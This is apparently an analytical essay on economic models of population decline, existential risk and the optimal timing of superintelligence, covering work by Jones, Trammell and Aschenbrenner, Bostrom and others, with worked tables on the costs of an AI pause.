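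An ideal planner, who does count those ideas, would have people spend 46 percent of their time raising and educating children. The population would then grow by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent a year, forever.

If the planner takes over too late, however, even the ideal policy leads to a shrinking population and a ceiling on technology. While the population shrinks, the stock of knowledge keeps rising, so each extra person's ideas add a smaller proportion to what humanity already knows, and the planner has less reason to want more people than parents do. It is too late once technological growth has slowed to about 0.1 percent a year, which takes about 240 years in Jones's model, starting from 1 percent. If the planner takes over when technology is growing by 0.25 percent a year, endless growth is still the best choice.

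A policy that would permanently restore growth if adopted in 2100 might no longer be worth adopting in 2300, by the same standard of welfare. Waiting could therefore mean losing that growth altogether, not just postponing it.

A small population in the trap could still have more children, but the planner declines because the gain seems too small. That judgment depends heavily on how much the planner values descendants for their own sake. With Jones's numbers, a planner who valued them about 13 percent more than parents do would choose a growing population at any date. People who hold the impersonal view, and so count the possible lives of future people, would probably value them far more than that. But if the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, the model may have no growing future, even for a planner who acts today. The trap is possible in theory, but its exact timing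 depends on assumptions about preferences that nobody can measure well.

### What a long pause would cost

In chapter 7 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a popular book on the interests of future generations, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that technological progress is threatened by both falling birth rates and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Research effort cannot keep multiplying as it did over the past century, because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever and the population is heading for decline. In his view, only a population boom or a breakthrough such as AI that can do research could prevent stagnation.

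This argument rests on much weaker assumptions than Jones's. It holds for any positive β and doesn't require the population to shrink forever. Its conclusion is also weaker, because it implies slower growth but no ceiling. Geruso and Spears describe the lasting decline that a ceiling would require. They point out that MacAskill describes a possible future in which ten billion people live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, whereas fewer than 30 billion births would remain if fertility settled permanently at the American rate. They describe a race between technology and depopulation that depopulation could win.

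A pause in AI blocks one of MacAskill's two ways of escaping stagnation for as long as it lasts, while the number of researchers who could later resume AI development falls. If that number fell by 1 percent a year, 61 percent of the researchers would remain after 50 years, 37 percent after 100 years and 14 percent after 200 years. Because the decline is exponential, these percentages also give the share of all human research after the pause begins that would still be to come when it ends.

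Suppose that today's workforce, if it stayed the same size, would need twenty years to finish developing safe and highly capable AI, but that the workforce starts to shrink on the day the pause begins.

| Length of pause | Researchers left | Time needed to finish afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22 years |
| 50 years | 61% | 40 years |
| 100 years | 37% | 78 years |
| 200 years | 14% | Never |

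After a 200-year pause, the remaining researchers and all their successors would do less than fourteen years' worth of work at today's staffing, so they would never finish a project that needed twenty. The twenty-year figure is only an illustration. They could still finish a project that needed five years of today's effort, but one that needed eighty could not be finished after a pause of only 25 years.

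The table also starts the decline too early. A fifty-year pause that began in 2027 would end in 2077. The United Nations projects that the world population will still be growing then. By the newer estimate, it would have been shrinking for about twenty years, but even a decline of 1 percent a year would have reduced the number of researchers by only a fifth. During a pause of ten or twenty years, population decline would remove almost no researchers. The damage comes from pauses of a century or more, so the population argument is weak against a short moratorium unless there is also reason to think that the moratorium will not end.

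### Could something make up for fewer people?

So far, falling birth rates have not slowed economies down. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) compared countries, and regions within the United States, over the past seventy years. According to MIT's summary, a birth rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 22 percent higher output per working-age adult forty years later, and total output did not fall. Firms short of young workers adopted labor-saving technology, and patents for such technology became more common.

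This is the best evidence against a simple link between fewer people and slower progress. But a country with few births can still use ideas from other countries, whereas a shrinking world has no outside source of ideas. Acemoglu and colleagues also compared countries by their losses in the Second World War. Military deaths, which fell mostly on young men, were associated with higher output per person later. Civilian deaths, which shrank the population without changing its age structure much, were associated with lower output. The gains seem to have come from a shortage of young workers, while a smaller population by itself seems to have done harm, as Jones's model would suggest.

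#### Talent in poorer countries

Most people live in countries that produce few new technologies, so many potential inventors never get the chance to invent. Jones allows for this when he says that the relevant population is that of the idea-creating countries, which may eventually include everyone.

If better schools and laboratories multiplied the world's effective researchers by five, a 1 percent annual decline would take about 160 years to bring the number back to today's level. That would more than make up for the loss from a pause of several decades. The ceiling would rise by a smaller factor than the number of researchers. With growth and decline both at 1 percent, β at 3 and λ at 1, five times as many researchers would raise it from 1.6 to 2.5 times today's level, and ten times as many would raise it to 3.1.

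The pool of potential researchers is also starting to shrink. Pielke (2025), in *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, cites figures from Fernández-Villaverde showing fertility rates of 1.06 in Colombia, 1.44 in Iran and 1.48 in Turkey, all below the US rate. Countries that once seemed to have a growing supply of talent may see it peak before they can use much of it.

#### A larger share of people in research

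A society that cared enough about progress could move more of its workers into research. Suppose that one person in a thousand does research today and that the share could rise to one in twenty, a fiftyfold increase. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, the rising share could hold the number of researchers constant for about 390 years. But with β at 3.1, keeping technology growing at 1 percent a year requires 3.1 percent more researchers every year. Their share of the population would then have to grow by about 4.1 percent a year, and it would reach one in twenty after about 95 years.

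So a determined society could put off the decline for centuries, though growth would be slow. It would also have to care for many more old people. Spears and colleagues calculate that if world fertility fell to East Asia's present level, there would eventually be about 150 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. Later retirement and machines that do care work would ease that burden.

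Better training might also compensate for having fewer researchers. Jones argues that sixteen years of schooling brings each generation to about the same level of skill. Skill could make up for falling numbers forever only if each generation gained more from the same years in school than the one before, and he finds no evidence of this. Other theorists leave more room for the possibility. *Can a negative population growth rate sustain a positive economic growth rate* (Bucci, 2023) models an economy that invests in both research and skills, in which the outcome depends on how strongly population growth affects the skills each person builds up.

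#### Selection for higher fertility

Hanson expects insular groups with many children to eventually reverse the decline. A group of one million people that doubled every 25 years would pass eight billion in about 325 years. Jones also mentions that such groups could reverse the decline, and notes that fertility among ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel has been above seven children per woman in recent decades.

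Geruso and Spears answer that, for centuries, the group's fertility would have to stay well above two and most of its children would have to keep its way of life. Fertility has been falling in nearly every group that researchers have followed, including all sixteen Indian groups that Geruso and Spears tracked by religion, region and education. Children also leave the groups they were born into. In populations with fewer than three births per woman, differences in fertility between families raise the average by only about 4 percent. Geruso and Spears also cite simulations in which inherited high fertility takes around seven centuries to have a major effect on the world population. *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, also listed in After the Spike's *Related Research*, adds that depopulation is likely under any model if even the more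 fertile groups come to want fewer than two children.

These replies are strong for the next two or three centuries but weak after that. Population-wide averages are a poor guide to small, strict communities, and the population would recover if even one group kept its fertility high and its children in the community. Selection therefore makes a permanent decline much less likely, but it would do little for a society that wants to resume AI research in 2150. A population that shrank by 1 percent a year for seven centuries would be less than a thousandth of its original size.

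#### AI in place of researchers

Jones, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick all say that AI could overturn their conclusions. Jones says that automation might keep living standards growing even as the population declines. In concluding remarks that Sawyer (2026) reproduces in *New Paper*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that AI or a shift in the makeup of the population could change everything.

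A pause may prevent some of that help, as Hanson worries. How much is lost depends on what existing models can do. Suppose research needs both people and machines, and machines account for a tenth of its output, meaning that 10 percent more machines yield about 1 percent more research. If the number of people falls by 1 percent a year, the number of machines must grow by 9 percent a year to keep total research effort from falling. If machines account for half, growth of 1 percent a year is enough.

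The world could manage either rate for decades, but not forever if people still had to build the chips and power plants, because a shrinking economy would eventually be able to make fewer machines. Research would stop depending on births entirely only if AI and robots could build and run their own replacements. How far a pause would leave the world from that point depends on when the pause begins. A halt to AI training in 2016 would have left people to do nearly all research. A halt in 2027 would leave models that already do part of it, and a later halt would probably leave better models.

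## Models of risk in a world that stops advancing

People who would accept a technological plateau usually do so for the sake of safety. A world that stopped inventing would never build a superintelligence that escaped human control, but it would still have nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and whatever AI existed when progress stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who have modelled such a world, argue that it would not be safe, because if existing technology carries a constant risk of catastrophe, however small, catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

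### The survival formula

The models start from the hazard rate, written δ (delta), which is the probability per year that a catastrophe occurs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count only human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare as a catastrophe. A tolerable plateau therefore does not count as one, as it would under Bostrom's wider definition. The probability S that civilization survives for t years is

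S = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ dt)

The integral adds up the hazard rates of all the years up to t. Its total over the whole future is the cumulative risk. If the cumulative risk is 0.1, the chance of survival is exp(−0.1), or about 90 percent. If it is 1, the chance is about 37 percent.

Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year. The integral reaches 0.1 after a century, 1 after a thousand years and 10 after ten thousand, when the chance of having survived is about 1 in 22,000. At any constant rate above zero, the integral grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero, so a lower constant rate only delays catastrophe. Humanity can survive forever only if the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough to keep the integral finite. If the rate started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the integral would total about 0.14, and humanity would have an 87 percent chance of never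 suffering a catastrophe.

The 0.1 percent figure comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which assumed it as the yearly chance of extinction. Nobody can measure such a rate. Bostrom points out that it implies a 9.5 percent chance per century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggests that Stern exaggerated the rate at least tenfold. The post adds that most of the disasters people worry about, including nuclear war, would probably leave survivors.

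### State risk

In 2014, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that technology poses to humanity. State risk accumulates with the time spent at a given level of technology, as it does while countries keep nuclear arsenals. Humanity runs a transition risk once, when it takes a particular technological step, such as switching on the first superintelligence.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider state risk alone, with a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology. A civilization that keeps advancing passes through each level once, and its risk at that level is the hazard rate multiplied by the time it spends there. Faster progress therefore lowers cumulative risk. Suppose a civilization must spend fifty years at an annual hazard rate of 0.1 percent and fifty more at 0.2 percent before it reaches safety. Its cumulative risk is 0.15 and its chance of survival is 86 percent.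 If it moves twice as fast, it reaches the more dangerous period sooner, but its cumulative risk falls to 0.075 and its chance of survival rises to 93 percent.

At the opposite extreme, a stagnant civilization stays at one level forever, and its cumulative risk is infinite. Returning to an earlier, safer level would not help if history repeated itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that resets the world to 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but people would have to relive the past century's nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialization and biological dangers. With enough repetitions, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. This example fits recurrent collapse better than a plateau, since a world that stayed at 1924 technology would never build nuclear weapons.

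Bostrom makes a similar point with a rocket, which can stay on the launch pad or in space for a long time. In midair, it could burn less fuel and hover to stay up longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out.

This model gives no reason to expect safety later. If more advanced technology never brings the hazard rate close to zero, cumulative risk is infinite at any speed, and catastrophe is certain whether or not progress stops. The argument for speed therefore applies only if further progress would eventually make the world safe.

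### State risk with safety policy

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argues that risk may follow a Kuznets curve, an inverted U that economists proposed for inequality and later for pollution. Risk rises while a society can destroy itself but is too poor to spend much on safety, and falls once it is rich enough to spend more. The peak is the "time of perils". His model has separate workforces for consumption and safety. In his first draft, from 2019, he warned that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future, but also that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research became much harder.

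The 2024 paper uses a simpler model. Technology A sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic monitoring. The hazard rate is

δ = c × A^a × x^b

where c is a constant. In the paper's worked example, a is 1 and b is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves and the hazard rate ends up half as high. Any society can therefore use growth to buy safety without becoming poorer, as long as b is larger than a.

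Whether it will do so depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ (gamma). At the paper's value of 1.5, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to about 35 percent of what it was. As people get richer, they care less about additional goods and have better lives to protect. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. After a certain point, the planner shifts a growing share of consumption to safety, and the hazard rate falls. This happens even if the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year and so cares little about distant generations.

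If γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate does not fall fast enough, and catastrophe is certain even under the best policy. Growth can then bring it sooner. With γ at 0.5 and the paper's other values, the hazard rate settles at 0.5 percent a year, and civilization lasts about 200 more years on average. If technology instead stopped advancing with the hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year, civilization would last about 1,000 more years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several estimates that put γ above 1.

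In their simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent today, peaks at nearly 0.2 percent about 25 years from now and eventually halves roughly every 170 years. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. The same numbers show what a halt would cost, assuming that the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent while progress stops and that the original path then resumes:

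| Length of halt | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 10 years | 64% |
| 100 years | 59% |
| 500 years | 39% |
| 1,000 years | 24% |
| Permanent | 0% |

In the model, a decade's pause makes almost no difference. The model gives a strong reason to avoid stagnation only if it lasts for centuries, which is also when a falling population causes harm.

Very slow growth does no better than none in this model. With the simulation's values, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time for survival to remain possible. Exponential growth easily meets this condition. A constant number of researchers would not meet it, because at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole US economy, technology would grow only with about the cube root of time. Over a thousand years, even a planner who was already spending on safety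 would lower the hazard rate by only about a fifth. A steady population that kept inventing slowly would therefore be doomed in the long run. However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose a and b partly to make the curve easy to see, so the fifth power is not an estimate.

### Transition risk

Stopping looks much better if the danger comes from new inventions. Suppose ten future inventions each carry a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving all ten, whether they take fifty years or five hundred. If it stops after three, the chance rises to 94 percent.

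To cover such cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power z. If z is 1, speed makes no difference to total risk. If z is 2, moving twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so total risk doubles. Rushing might increase total risk because it leaves no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. If transition risk is the only risk, a complete halt is safest whatever the value of z, because humanity never reaches the dangerous steps.

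Safety policy makes speed less dangerous in this model too. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens costs the same whether one laboratory or ten are running risky experiments, so a society that runs the experiments at the same time pays for protection once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their equation overstates this saving, since every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. With common values of γ, they find that a brief acceleration lowers total risk once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety. Before then, which in their simulation means for about the next 25 years, it does so only if z is below 1.

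Real technologies carry both kinds of risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies the distinction to AI, where operating a model creates one hazard and advancing to a stronger one creates another. A pause removes the hazard of advancing while it lasts, but the hazard from existing models continues. Slowing down without stopping is worse in one respect, because the same advances take more months, which adds exposure to the hazard of operating models.

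The riskier a technological step is, the longer it takes for the risk of refusing it to match the risk of taking it. If a world refuses a step with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and then faces a 0.1 percent annual risk of catastrophe, its cumulative risk reaches 10 percent after about 105 years. For the 75 percent chance of losing control of AI that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the break-even time is almost 1,400 years. Both figures assume that the world would be safe after taking the step. If it would still face a 0.1 percent annual risk, refusing the step is safer at every date.

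### The December 2025 revision

In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner called the supposed trade-off between growth and long-run survival "typically illusory". They also wrote, in the abstract of their working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024), that acceleration typically makes catastrophe less likely. Their revision of December 23, 2025 (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) focuses on the speed of progress that minimizes total risk, which they say is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster progress brings both more consumption and more safety up to that speed, but beyond it the two conflict.

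The business publication 2PM quotes more of the revised text in *Strategy* (2026). If hurrying makes each step more dangerous, the safest speed is finite. It is still above zero as long as there is any state risk, because zero growth leaves state risk infinite and any speed that leads to eventual safety does better. The revision also criticizes earlier research for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, which it would be only if existing technology posed no danger.

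This is a weaker claim than "faster is safer". If AI is now advancing faster than the safest speed, slowing it would reduce risk, though stopping all technological progress forever would not. 2PM nonetheless says that slowing technological progress usually increases the danger to civilization, and that risk "is outrun". That goes further than the revised result, which does not establish whether progress is now faster or slower than the safest speed.

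### Doubts that risk will ever fall

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption that a time of perils will end. It requires risk to be high now, then fall almost to nothing and stay there for a very long time, and Thorstad sees no good argument that it will. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it. He objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treats consumption as the source of danger, but the risks people fear most, such as rogue AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology. If so, a society could become willing to consume less without becoming much safer.

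Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their newer model survives this criticism, and it does make technology itself raise the hazard rate. But another of Thorstad's objections still applies, because the new model also assumes a planner who chooses the best policy. Safety is a global public good, and even the largest country bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe, so every country has a reason to leave the cost to others. Extra spending doesn't always increase safety either. Thorstad gives the example that technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it.

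In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, one participant doubted that wealth was the deciding factor. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that fear can persist however rich they become. This is a serious problem for the Kuznets curve, because nuclear states have grown much richer without giving up their arsenals. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), however, finds that the data are consistent with the prediction that societies increasingly favor safety over growth. But much of that evidence concerns everyday dangers, where the people who pay for safety also benefit from it.

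If Thorstad is right, stagnation is much less distinctively bad, because long-run survival would be impossible with or without progress. Humanity could choose only how long it lasts and how well people live in the meantime. The forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a related worry that humanity may still be at the low-risk start of the risk curve, with a very high peak ahead. If crossing the peak means a cumulative risk of 3, only 5 percent of civilizations would survive it. Staying at the start with a hazard rate of 0.01 percent would give humanity 10,000 more years on average but no chance of lasting forever. Someone who counts only the very long future should still prefer to cross, but someone who cares mainly about the next hundred generations should not.

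### Technologies that advance at different speeds

The results about state risk assume that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this assumption matters with an example in which the hazard rate is A × x. Here x falls as 1 ÷ (1 + t)² because safety measures improve on their own schedule. If A grows with the square root of time, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If people speed up A so that it grows with the 1.5th power of time, but safety measures improve no faster, cumulative risk becomes infinite and survival is impossible.

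Slowing AI changes only one technology, so the results do not apply to it directly. Holding back methods for making pathogens while vaccine research continues may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down both, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note. They add that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technology, since in their model growth produces safety through strict regulation. They support measures to reduce risk today when these are well targeted and do little to slow broad progress.

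That advice is hard to apply to AI because AI contributes to research in so many fields. A ban on AI research tools would slow protective work along with other research, and would resemble the general stagnation in the models more than a pause that left existing AI in use would.

### Whether danger stays constant after invention stops

If technology stopped advancing, the hazard rate could fall, because part of today's danger comes from technology that does not exist yet. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of a human-caused existential catastrophe within a century at about 19 percent, with AI accounting for more than half. Without AI, unforeseen technologies and a few miscellaneous dangers, his estimates add up to less than 4 percent a century, or about 0.04 percent a year. Halting progress today might therefore cut the hazard rate by about four-fifths at once, and most of the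 remaining risk would come from engineered pandemics.

The remaining danger could also shrink without new inventions. Governments could sign treaties, dismantle weapons and spread existing vaccines and safety practices more widely. If such work lowered an annual hazard rate of 0.1 percent by 1 percent every year, the hazard would add up to 0.1 over all time, and a stagnant world would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving. But the decline would have to continue forever. If the rate stopped falling at 0.01 percent, catastrophe would still be certain, after an average wait of 10,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model leaves out this kind of improvement because its hazard rate depends only on technology and safety spending.

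Risk could also grow after technology stops advancing. The Progress Forum post *safe stasis fallacy* argues that society keeps changing even when technology does not. Its example is the campaign against nuclear power. Where the campaign succeeded, people burned more coal because demand for energy kept rising. Similarly, methods for engineering a virus could become cheaper and spread to more laboratories long after scientists had stopped discovering new ones. A stagnant economy might also give countries more reason to fight over what they had, and fewer ways to recover from the damage.

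### How long a plateau can last

Bostrom thinks a technological plateau is less likely to last the longer the period considered. Humanity now lies in a narrow range between the minimum technology needed for survival and technological maturity, and over a long enough time something will push it out of that range, into renewed progress or into collapse and perhaps extinction. Endlessly recurring collapse is also unlikely, because it requires a cause that destroys every civilization but never kills everyone, and that no civilization learns to avoid. *The Future of Humanity* also called stasis near today's level implausible because it would break with long-established trends. At the growth rates of the half century before the paper, the world would be almost fifty times richer by 2100. Falling birth rates make that extrapolation less persuasive than it was in 2009.

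A simple illustration shows how the two exits compete. Suppose that in every year of a plateau there is a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 1 percent chance that progress resumes. Whichever happens first ends the plateau. The chance that catastrophe comes first is the hazard rate divided by the sum of the two rates, 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 percent. The plateau lasts 91 years on average, and fewer than one in 200 would last five centuries. The other rows change the made-up rates:

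| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Yearly chance that progress resumes | Catastrophe comes first | Average length of plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 500 years |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% | about 900 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 99 years |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 years |

In this illustration, every plateau eventually ends in either renewed progress or catastrophe. For a plateau to have even odds of lasting a billion years, the combined chance of these endings would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 billion a year. A global regime of the kind Bostrom imagined is the most plausible way to keep both chances that low, since its surveillance could suppress dangerous weapons and new inventions. His argument is weakest against such a regime, but the regime would still have to avoid civil war, decay and a change of mind among its rulers for longer than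 any institution has lasted.

Natural hazards would be unlikely to drive humanity extinct early in a plateau. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the record of natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species, that puts the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. The Stern figure is at least 870 times higher. If people on a plateau could remove every human-made danger, they could expect to survive for hundreds of thousands of years. That would leave ample time for progress to resume, even if the chance of that were only 0.01 percent a year.

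The constant 1 percent annual chance of resuming progress is optimistic if the population keeps shrinking. Suppose the chance starts at 1 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, in step with the workforce, while the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent. Catastrophe then comes first about 41 percent of the time instead of 9 percent. Even without a catastrophe, progress would never resume in 37 percent of cases. A recovery in births would stop the chance from falling. If the recovery took seven centuries, as in the simulations Geruso and Spears cite, humanity would have an even chance of surviving until then at the Stern rate, and a 93 percent chance at a tenth of that rate.

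## Models of how long a delay is worth

Two papers by Bostrom estimate how long a delay humanity should accept for the sake of safety. *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts all the lives that could ever exist, finds that a delay of over ten million years can be worth it if it lowers existential risk by one percentage point. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only people alive now, finds that the best delay is usually a few months or a few years.

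"Astronomical Waste" (2003) starts from the fact that galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for at least a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose at most 1 percent of that time, and raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would be worth about as much. A century's delay would lose at most one ten-millionth of the future, so on the impersonal view, which counts possible future lives equally with present ones, almost any gain in safety justifies it.

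### How long existing people should wait

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure diseases and reverse aging. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, people alive now have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, and stays there. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

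(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

Waiting is a third option, because safety research could lower the risk in the meantime. In the version of the model with a delay, life expectancy is highest if people wait for

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

- t* is the best wait, in years. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.
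- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research lowers that chance. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- m0 is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025.
- m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.0007.

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the number in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243, or about 2.68. Its natural logarithm is 0.987, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a best wait of 9.4 years. Life expectancy is then about 910 years, compared with 700 for a launch today and about 430 for a launch after 50 years. If the risk starts at 20 percent instead, the best wait is 8 months.

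Under the formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r), which is 19 percent in both examples. At that point, another year of research would save about as many people from a failed launch as would die of ordinary causes during the year. The threshold stays the same as time passes, so a later generation using the same rule would not restart the wait.

Bostrom gives these waits for a range of starting risks and rates of safety progress:

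| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

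Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely falls, waiting reduces it too little to be worthwhile. Nearly all of these waits are far shorter than the century or more it would take for a shrinking population to seriously hinder research.

### What the answer depends on

One commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, called the 1,400 years arbitrary. The exact figure hardly affects the best wait as long as it is large, because the wait then depends mainly on the chance of living to see a successful launch. If success brought a million years of life, the best wait in the 50 percent example would fall only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. If success added just 20 years to people's lives, the best wait would rise to about 19.5 years.

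The value people place on distant years matters more. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18. The break-even risk for a launch today then drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. Bostrom also works out what happens if life after superintelligence is twice as good, and if each extra year is worth less to people who already expect a long life. With risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best waits are:

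| Assumptions | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Same, and later life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Same, and extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The assumption about ordinary deaths has a larger effect than any of these. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives an average of 40 remaining years, but most real deaths come in old age, and most people are far from it. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. That rate would rise as the people now alive grew older but would stay well below 2.5 percent for decades. With a realistic death rate, the best wait in the 50 percent example is between 15 and 20 years, about twice as long as in the basic model.

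The best wait also depends on how long a person has left to live. In the same example, a person with 10 years left should want a launch after about 4 months, while a person with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off usually shortens the best wait, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

#### Pausing before or after superintelligence exists

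In a longer version of the model, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then test it directly. He assumes the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for five more years, and 2 percent after that.

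Nick Bostrom sums up his strategy of building superintelligence quickly and then pausing before release as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In his models, the best pause is usually between a few months and six years. In one scenario, superintelligence would otherwise be ten years away and its starting risk is 50 percent. The best plan is then to build it as soon as possible, pause for 1.3 years and release it 8.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived.

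The best pause is often exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points where he assumes that safety research slows down. These lengths mostly reflect his guesses about how long safety research stays productive. The case for a late pause depends on the more general claim that safety research becomes much more useful once the dangerous system exists.

A longer pause becomes more worthwhile if death rates fall before the launch. If they dropped to 1 in 1,400 a year during the pause, the best pause for a system with a 50 percent starting risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years in one scenario, or to 15 years with a lower discount rate. Better medicine, perhaps developed with existing AI, would mean fewer people die during a long pause. If safety tests can show how dangerous a system is, developers should fix a rule for responding to the results and let that rule determine the launch date. With such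 tests, the average best pause ranges from 3 months to 5 years across Bostrom's eight scenarios. It is longer than without tests in four of them and shorter in the other four.

### Models that count income

Bostrom accepts high risks because a successful launch brings a very long life. Economists who count the benefit mainly as income often reach more cautious answers. Charles Jones, who proved the Empty Planet result, takes this approach in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing human extinction. Society decides how many years to use it before shutting it off permanently.

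In Jones's model, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones assumes that this value is now about six. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk, the ratio is 10, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, they would give up more consumption for an extra year of life, and they should stop using AI when that year is worth ten times a year's consumption.

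The stopping point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If γ is 1, society uses AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the cumulative chance of extinction is 33 percent.
- If γ is 2, society stops after about 4.5 years. Consumption is 57 percent higher, and the chance of extinction is about 4 percent.
- If the yearly extinction risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society never starts, because 10 ÷ 2 is less than six.

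With γ at 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-time extinction risk of no more than 14 percent, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more goods. Extra years of life keep their value much better as people get richer. Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

In Jones's basic model, society chooses to stop advancing permanently, and it is safe once it stops because all the danger comes from AI. Adding the dangers of other technology, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do, would make stopping less attractive.

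In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised 2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare scenarios for transformative AI, meaning AI that can outperform people at all economically valuable work. The scenarios range from extinction to economic abundance. They find that a representative person would spend heavily on safety research even if catastrophe were unlikely, and in some cases would prefer that nobody ever build transformative AI.

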